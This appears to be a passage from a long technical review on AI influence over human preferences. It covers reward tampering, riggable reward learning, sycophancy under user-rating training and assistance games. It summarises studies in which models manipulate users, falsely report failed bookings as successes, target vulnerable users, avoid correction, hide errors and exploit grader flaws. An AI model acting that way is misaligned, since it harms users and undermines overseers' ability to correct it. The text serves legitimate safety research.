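Shortening the horizon can keep a learner from changing what its evaluator wants, but only if making the change scores less at first. A myopic recommender would keep showing documentaries because the evening spent hooking the viewer scores less than a documentary. If that evening scored 1.5, more than a documentary, the myopic recommender would choose it. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied later. A learner with a longer horizon takes that later dissatisfaction into account, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

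Under constrained real-time reward, the AI maximises real-time reward but must let the person's values develop exactly as they would if it did nothing. This prevents manipulation but also rules out much of what people go to a tutor or therapist for. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

### Scoring by values the AI did not shape

Initial reward uses R_θ0, the person's reward function at the start, to score every step. Reward modelling may work this way if developers learn a reward model once and then train a policy on it. The recommender would get no reward from the viewer's new enthusiasm for gossip shows.

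The drawback is "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, the AI's best policy is to keep showing him theories and to pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Learning his values again later may not help, because the AI has kept him asking for more theories.

Initial reward can also favour changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that uses his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then score each step at −10. Real-time reward does badly with Bob, but an AI that uses it will leave Derek alone because his later unhappiness counts.

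Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the values the person would have had without the AI. Suppose the viewer would have come to prefer gossip shows after five evenings anyway. An AI maximising initial reward would show documentaries on all ten evenings. An AI maximising natural shifts reward would show five evenings of documentaries and then five of gossip shows, for a total reward of 15. But natural shifts reward gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop beyond what would have happened anyway. The AI would also still push Derek into poetry, because his ambition would have lasted without it.

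With privileged reward, the designer selects one reward function and uses it throughout. This works well if the choice is right. One proposal of this kind, coherent extrapolated volition, would use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that state to ask them. A designer who selected Derek's ambition would still make him miserable.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

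The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, compares a policy π with inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ. The AI then chooses a policy from this group that no other member beats, meaning that no other is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

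The recommender's influence fails this test because it scores 0 by the viewer's old values, while inaction scores 10. It would pass if the old values gave 1.2 to each of the last nine evenings, as they might for someone who has always meant to learn Spanish and needs a push to start. Influence would then total 10.8 by the old values and 18 by the new ones, so the viewer would prefer it to inaction by either set of values.

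The drawback is that any reachable version of a person can veto a policy, including a version that only manipulation could produce. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The researchers suggest that when this happens, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

### Feedback tampering

A learner can affect the reward function it will have later by changing a person's values, avoiding the person, or altering their corrections. These are all forms of feedback tampering, in which a learner influences the feedback from which its reward function is inferred.

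*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The user corrects this function if the agent visits. The grid also has two tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

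One remedy is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from having an easier one later. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own future actions. If it foresees that a correction will change them, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because that scores highest under its current function. If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. The user then corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

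The second design has drawbacks too. Because the agent doesn't plan for corrections, it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out. The guarantee also holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

With a viewer, such an agent would behave much like one that uses the initial reward with regular updates. It would not hook the viewer on gossip shows, but it would switch to them if the viewer's tastes changed for other reasons. It would still push Derek into poetry, because that is what he currently wants.

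### Learning processes that an agent cannot steer

An agent that plans for future corrections without trying to affect them needs a different kind of learning process. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe two properties such a process might have. They define a learning process ρ by P(R | h, ρ), the probability it assigns to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

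A process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to learn. That is,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h, ρ) R, summed over all histories h and reward functions R

is the same for every π, and remains so from any point partway through.

A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent can discover but not change:

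P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

Here η is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The history h affects only what the agent believes about μ.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal. The type of learning process depends on what the child knows about the parents.

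| What the child knows | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | May change the answer, but the child cannot predict how | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

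In the riggable case, the child chooses a goal instead of learning one. The recommender has the same choice under final reward, because it can predict that documentaries will leave the viewer with the old values and that hooking the viewer will produce the new ones.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet the reward functions for becoming a banker and becoming a doctor would each have scored asking the father 1 higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process either leads to this kind of certain loss or would do so if its reward functions were relabelled, and that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never suffers it.

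An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because, with or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

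### The counterfactual remedy and its cost

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the agent use the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

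The researchers tested the idea on a grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent accepts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each career a probability of one half if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have got by going straight to the mother. The researchers treat that answer as correct.

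| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

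The second row is the most troubling. The agent avoids asking because it knows that both parents would say "doctor". It does not deceive or pressure anyone, so an overseer who only checked how it treated people would find nothing wrong.

The remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so keeping the process open to correction makes it harder to protect from the agent. Designers must also define terms such as "asking a parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply.

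A counterfactual agent may also ignore a sincere change of mind. Suppose a viewer discovers opera through a recommender and loves it. The recommender will disregard this new taste if the viewer would never have found opera under the fixed policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* adds that the agent must predict what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred, which can take a lot of computation.

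The same paper describes an alternative called direct learning, which treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and all feedback as evidence about it. The agent seeks informative feedback, so it gains nothing from a correction that it has distorted itself. But its designers must specify how feedback relates to what people want, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Because it seeks information, the agent might also interrogate its user by force.

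All these remedies work best when there is a correct reward function for the agent to find. The reward-tampering paper assumes a fixed intended task. But Alice's wishes really have changed, so it is unclear what the agent should be trying to discover.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their opinions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how far sycophancy can go when users' ratings serve as the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the most positive and negative conversations, then collected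 new ones with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings, but the ratings rose for different reasons.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why its ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, violence or theft | The users already wanted support for these urges |
| Political questions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | The users already held the views |
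| Help with bookings | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or put users off the trip | The users could not see the error |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks | The users took the step, enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly |

In the first two settings, the model exploited tastes that the simulated users had from the start. The booking setting mainly concerns misled evaluators. The advice setting was the only one where the model raised its later ratings by changing the user's life, and the researchers had designed that simulation so that harmful choices led to good experiences. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. The result is evidence that a model can learn to raise its ratings this way when its environment allows it, but not that real people come to want what a chatbot encourages.

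The model could also target particular users. In the therapy setting, the researchers gave some users background details implying they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and made only these users reward harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement while giving the rest suitable advice, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the harm.

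Standard tests did not reliably reveal the manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse for sycophancy and toxicity than the original model. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering out conversations that another language model flagged as problematic worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

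These experiments used one small model from 2024 and no human users, so they are more useful for showing which behaviors ratings can reward than for estimating how often current chatbots manipulate people.

### Telling an old taste from a new one

Flattery can come to dominate a learner's behavior even when the reward giver's taste for it is fixed, as in the toy model at the start, so a model's sycophancy does not show that its users have changed.

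Suppose two people have used a chatbot for three months, and both now give flattering answers an 8 and plain answers a 5. The first person gave the same scores on the first day, but the second began by giving flattering answers a 6 and plain answers a 7. Only the second person came to prefer flattery while using the chatbot, and nobody could tell this from the final scores alone.

A researcher could test whether a chatbot changes what its users want by asking them to rate the same set of answers before and after months of use. If the answers were different, the ratings might rise simply because the chatbot had improved. Tastes also change for other reasons, so the study would need to assign some people at random to a plainer chatbot. This second group would serve as a baseline, like the inaction policy in a DR-MDP.

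Even then, users might score flattery higher because of a false belief, such as that the chatbot praises only good work. The researcher could test this by telling them that it praises nearly everything and asking them to rate the answers again. If they still preferred flattery, that would be better evidence that what they want has changed.

The simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues cannot settle this question, because the researchers' instructions determined what those users would reward.

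### The dispute over legitimate change

Evidence that a chatbot changed its users' preferences would not show that the change was wrong. People pay teachers and therapists to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes the difficulty of judging such changes, using the example of an AI personal trainer and its user, Diana. When Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, she does not want the trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once a nudge gets her moving, she is glad of it and wants more nudges.

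The paper gives Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. Her tired self scores a nudge at −100, and her energised self scores it at 100. Many people would still approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Any rule based only on the states, transitions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right, it will get at least one case wrong.

One reply is that the model must have left something out. For example, Bob's new views may rest on falsehoods while Diana's do not, and a fuller model would include this difference. The researchers accept that the model is incomplete but doubt that anyone could reliably get all the relevant information from people, especially in the form of rewards. A social media feed would need this information for every hobby, holiday and political party it might promote.

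Another reply, in defense of real-time reward, is that if Bob's scores are correct, he gains more than he loses by becoming a conspiracy theorist, so the AI should turn him into one. The researchers answer that this relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is the sum of their welfare at each moment, and that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale.

They also point out that the scores could lead to a contest. If present-day Bob knew how the AI would use his −100, he could protect himself over a long horizon by changing it to −10,000. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own 100 to match, and this could continue with no natural end.

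People also disagree about what counts as a change of preference. Someone who turns down a second breakfast has not come to dislike breakfast, and someone who stops buying a product after learning it is dangerous may want the same things as before. In the DR-MDP, a change in anything the reward-learning method fails to separate from preference counts as a change of preference, so a better method could reclassify some apparent changes of preference as changes of belief or appetite. The researchers doubt that any method will remove all such apparent changes.

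A person's own wishes about how they change might help to settle some cases. Diana might have hired the trainer because she knows what she is like when she is tired, and Bob might have asked his feed to keep conspiracy theories away from him. A DR-MDP can reflect such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not changes in a person's values. Even an explicit wish may not settle a case, because the person may later reject it, as Alice does when she wants her assistant to disregard her earlier instruction to ignore her later requests.

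## Assistance games, in which both sides share one goal

The recommender gained from hooking its viewer on gossip shows because the viewer's new tastes then set its reward. An assistance game is meant to remove that gain. The person and the machine both try to maximise one reward function that only the person knows, and the machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence about that function rather than as a reward.

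Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed the best-known version of an assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They point out that a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could watch someone make coffee every morning, infer that coffee is rewarding, and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to increase the person's reward, so it learns to make coffee for them.

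### The game and its single-agent equivalent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, and A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ after both have acted.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both sides receive if the true parameter is θ.
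- P₀ is the joint distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor.

Only the person sees θ, but both sides know P₀. At each step they act at the same time, and then each sees what the other did. The robot never observes the reward, so it can only estimate the reward from its belief about θ.

One can find the best pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The person takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator, who knows the rule, learns something about θ from that action. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single agent that cannot see the full state. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The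 robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

With five human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly 10 million, to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already has full information. The method also works for people who do not act perfectly rationally.

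### Teaching through action

An example from the 2016 paper shows why the person's best action may differ from what they would do alone. The person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

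Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more.

| The person makes | Reward | The robot then makes | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

A person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would take that choice as a sign of a strong preference for staples, so the person does better to give up 0.02 in immediate reward and make one of each. The two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

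The robot then has to change its interpretation too. If it assumed that the person was acting alone, it would take "one of each" to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, because only a person with that value would choose it. When the person is teaching, the same action means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. Here the robot makes 50 of each under either interpretation, so neither side needs to adjust further. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because few people have tastes that close to even.

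Teachers in the dog-training experiments also seemed to be communicating, but they used rewards, whereas here the person communicates by doing part of the task.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area of a map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

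φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) counts the features of the map that the path visits, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with parameters θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator values teaching. This demonstrator visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations, even though it still interpreted them as coming from an expert. It did best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat noisy. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, while expecting perfection meant that too many reward functions predicted the same path for the robot to tell them apart.

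These demonstrators were programs. The experiment shows that teaching pays, but not that people will teach in this way.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Reward modelling usually separates learning a reward function from optimising it, whereas in an assistance game the machine learns and acts in the same process. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two designs. According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), the main difference is that an assistant treats the person as part of its environment, so it can make plans that depend on feedback it has not yet received.

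Suppose the office robot has seen no demonstration. It can earn 50 by making 50 of each item, whatever θ is, or an average of 45 by making 90 of one item. If it knew θ, it would average about 67.8. Learning θ before acting would therefore raise its average reward by up to 17.8, so the robot should ask, or wait for the person to return, if doing so reduces its reward by less than that.

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does. If the robot already knows that θ is below 4/9, making 90 staples is the best choice for every remaining value, so further questions are no use. In a separate learning stage aimed at estimating θ accurately, the robot would still ask questions to find out whether θ was 0.1 or 0.3. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same point about its own method, in which the assistant reduces its uncertainty only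 where this matters for its decisions.

An assistant that expects to learn more also has a reason to start with work that is useful for every possible goal. The office robot could cut wire, which both products need, and shape it later. This caution depends on the prospect of learning more, not on uncertainty alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once no more information can arrive, the robot should act on its average estimate of θ as if it were certain of that value.

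Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, add a practical reason to combine the stages. People usually choose their rewards or demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help the agent.

### The argument that a shared goal prevents manipulation

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) claim in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on the person's feedback. The office robot could trick the person into making two staples, but that would make its evidence about θ less reliable without changing θ. Since no action can change θ, the learning process is uninfluenceable in the sense of the previous section.

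*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the argument works. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment or do nothing. The experiment is worth 1 to both sides if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and both sides get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas ordinary RLHF taught the agent in the earlier CUDA example to hide them.

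The argument is sound within the model, but it requires that the person has a fixed θ and knows it, that the assistant understands how θ leads to behaviour, and that nobody else's goals are involved.

### A mistaken model of the person

People often act before they know what they like. Suppose someone new to a town tries café B on Monday to find out what it is like. An assistant that assumes people choose what they prefer will book café B for the rest of the week, and the person may never discover that they like café A more. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies this problem with simulated people who learn the value of several options through experience. An assistant with the correct model of their learning improved results for all four suboptimal kinds of learner, but an assistant that ignored their learning could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

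Such a failure leaves the person with a life arranged around a preference they don't have, even though it involves no deception. *Zero-Shot Assistance* describes one remedy, which is to infer a person's biases together with their reward function. It also cites a 2021 finding that biases can make behaviour more informative about what someone wants, provided the observer models the biases correctly.

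Another remedy is for the assistant to help without inferring the person's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues propose increasing the person's empowerment, roughly their ability to reach different outcomes. In their example, a person faces four doors, and a robot that tries to infer the goal mistakenly picks door B. A robot that increases empowerment opens doors B and C but leaves A, which is too small for the person, and D, which leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea over many time steps, because even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. The drawback is that the robot ignores evidence about which door the person wants, so a person who needs help to get through one door quickly may gain little from having two open.

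### Rewards that depend on the machine's own action

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* challenges the assumption that people have a fixed θ and know it. Suppose the robot can begin by manipulating the person, for example with propaganda or drugs. The person will pursue one reward function if manipulated and another if not. The robot could treat the person as having had a single compound goal all along, namely the first reward function after manipulation and the second without it. On this reading, the robot only learns about a fixed goal and never changes it, even though in practice it still chooses which reward function the person will pursue.

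With the scores in the television example, a recommender that shared this compound goal would hook the viewer, because doing so totals 18 and leaving the viewer alone totals 10. However, the viewer's behaviour does not determine these scores. If every score under the new values were halved, the hooked viewer would still choose gossip shows over documentaries every evening, but hooking the viewer would total only 9, so the recommender would leave the viewer alone. The recommender must therefore assume a scale for the new scores before it can decide.

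The post considers scaling the two reward functions so that neither is easier to satisfy, which would remove the pressure to choose one over the other. But it is hard to recognise which goals are compound, since any simple goal can be redescribed as a mixture of others. A preference for simple explanations might not help, because it is easier to describe someone injected with heroin as a seeker of heroin than to describe an ordinary person.

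One commenter replied that the game would need a hidden variable for the person's internal state, which would bring it close to a DR-MDP and its problem of whose values count. Another thought the problem was minor, since we can hardly expect an AI to work out what people want if they can't do so themselves. That is a fair reply when a person is merely undecided, but it is less persuasive when the AI's action caused the confusion.

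### Steering what another machine learns

A shared goal gives an assistant no reason to respect people whose goals it does not share. Ward describes two pairs, each a person and their assistant, who want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each person says which vaccine they prefer, and the assistants then produce the vaccines. One assistant can poison the person in the other pair, who then gives no feedback. It has an incentive to do this because it changes what the other assistant learns and therefore makes.

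As a remedy, Ward proposes the shared value prior, in which each assistant assumes that all people want similar things. The assistant can then learn about its own goal from the other person's choices, so it has a reason to observe them without interfering.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this protection is temporary. In the office example, a robot that knows nothing about θ could gain up to 17.8 by watching a second person with identical tastes, so it would rather watch that person than silence them for a gain of 10. Once its own person has told it θ, it gains nothing by watching but would still gain 10 by silencing the second person. Ward accepted the problem and suggested that assistants might stay uncertain for longer if their designers modelled preferences as changing over time. He was not sure he endorsed this prior himself, but thought some assumption of this type was the right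 kind of solution.

He also proves that manipulation can destroy the evidence that all such assistants rely on. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and chooses that behaviour regardless of what the person wants, then an observer can learn nothing about the person's wishes from their behaviour. An observer who is only unsure whether the person was manipulated also loses information.

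Conflict between people who want different things remains when they share an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) studies one robot that serves several people with different payoffs, and notes that impossibility theorems about voting apply to this setting.

### Hiding information for the person's benefit

An assistant that shares a person's goal perfectly may still have reasons to limit what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the person more. They find three incentives for such interference.

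An assistant may leave out information to convey something it has no other way to communicate. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software. The best assistant removes the incompatible versions from the list. If two of the five available versions are compatible, a person who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

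Whether this counts as a loss of information depends on what the person knows about the assistant. Someone who knows its policy can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies avoids interference when the assistant's whole policy is judged in this way. Someone who knows the policy can also keep accurate probabilities about the world, so Emmons and colleagues call the behavior interference, not deception. The incentive to interfere also disappears if the assistant can tell the person what it knows, although messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

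An assistant can also have an incentive to mislead a person in order to learn what they want, which is more troubling. Suppose a person must choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and the assistant is trying to learn whether they prefer machines with graphics processors. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and watch which one the person picks. The assistant shows the person something false, but does so for their own good, because what it learns helps it choose for them later. The person could prevent this by stating their preference, but Emmons and colleagues point out that constant questions would be a burden if the assistant had many decisions to make.

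The remaining incentive comes from human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact values, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better. The person chooses according to the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes are more common when the options are close in value.

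| What the person reads | Apparent value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73.1% or 99.9% | 3.86 |

The summary is slightly better because it hides the cases in which the choice hardly matters and the person would therefore be careless. This depends on the Boltzmann model being right, since a real reader might find the manual just as easy to follow when the stakes are low.

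In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how much the assistant knew and how well the person chose. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding every product but one, which effectively made the choice for the person. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, hiding products only lowered the reward. These results come from one simple game without human subjects, but they suggest that a well-meaning assistant may hide information, so an overseer cannot treat every hidden fact as a sign of bad intentions. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

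### Scaling up to a building game

Most earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues created a game based on Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both sides receive a reward of 1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned not to build. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This helped a little, but they warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. An assistant that shares the person's reward does not have this motive.

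In their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose what to do. The network trained with a simulated person, so the quality of the simulation mattered. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five real players.

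The next table compares AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, all working with this simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what a person would build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

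Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built some walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

This is good evidence that the approach can work with a very large number of goals, but weaker evidence that it beats current methods, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF. Using house plans as goals also leaves the hardest objections untested, since the player can see exactly what they want and nothing the assistant does will change it.

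Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version of assistance games for language models in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge detected the deception. But training would then depend on the judge's score, so an assistant that could fool the judge would have the same incentive to deceive as in RLHF. Hidden tests, which they suggest for programming tasks, would be harder to cheat but exist for fewer tasks.

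### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it finds a good solution. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that repeats over T rounds. In each round the person sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both learn the reward. They measure success by

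Regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would earn 0.9 a round, the two sides are therefore guaranteed an average of about 0.57 a round in a long game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is hard because there are so many possible pairs, about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions on each side.

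The two sides must also coordinate without a common language. To do this, the person works out what a central planner would have both of them do and plays the human half of the plan. The person changes plans only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn the other half by trial and error. Total regret then grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows roughly as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the average loss over 10,000 rounds is 0.1 a round without the code and 0.01 with it.

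Real people are unlikely to follow such an algorithm, and in practice somebody would have to report the reward to the assistant after every round. The proof also assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant's help changed what the person wanted.

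## Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

An assistant in an assistance game uses people's behaviour as evidence about a goal it shares with them. A model trained by reward might use similar evidence to work out what its grader will score highly. Such a model would be a reward-seeker in the strict sense, because it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Few of the results so far require assuming that a model does this.

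### Whether reward becomes the goal

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two views. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward does not generally become the goal of the agents it trains. The writer Gwern replies that it does for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Turner argues that a policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. In the update formula, reward is part of the score Ψ, which only scales a change to the parameters. If a cleaning robot picks up a can because it has recognised rubbish, the reward strengthens the link between recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens a thought about reward only if that thought helped produce the action. The robot might later learn that a button on its controller triggers reward and still have no motive to press it.

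Training selects just as strongly for policies that aim at something that always accompanies reward as for policies that aim at reward itself. If every rewarded action put rubbish in a bin, a robot that aimed to put rubbish in bins would score as well as one that aimed at reward. This weakens the reply that training selects for policies that aim at reward because they should earn a lot of it.

Reward can therefore favour one disposition over another only when the two earn different amounts. Suppose a language model tries to solve the problem as asked in half its programming tasks, and works out what the grader checks in the other half. If both approaches earn 0.90 on average, Ψ averages zero for each, and training pushes the model towards neither. If flaws in the grader let the second approach earn 0.98, the overall average is 0.94. Ψ then averages +0.04 for studying the grader and −0.04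 for solving the problem, so the model gradually shifts towards studying the grader. Turner's argument is strongest when the reward closely matches the intended task, but graders often have errors that a policy can exploit.

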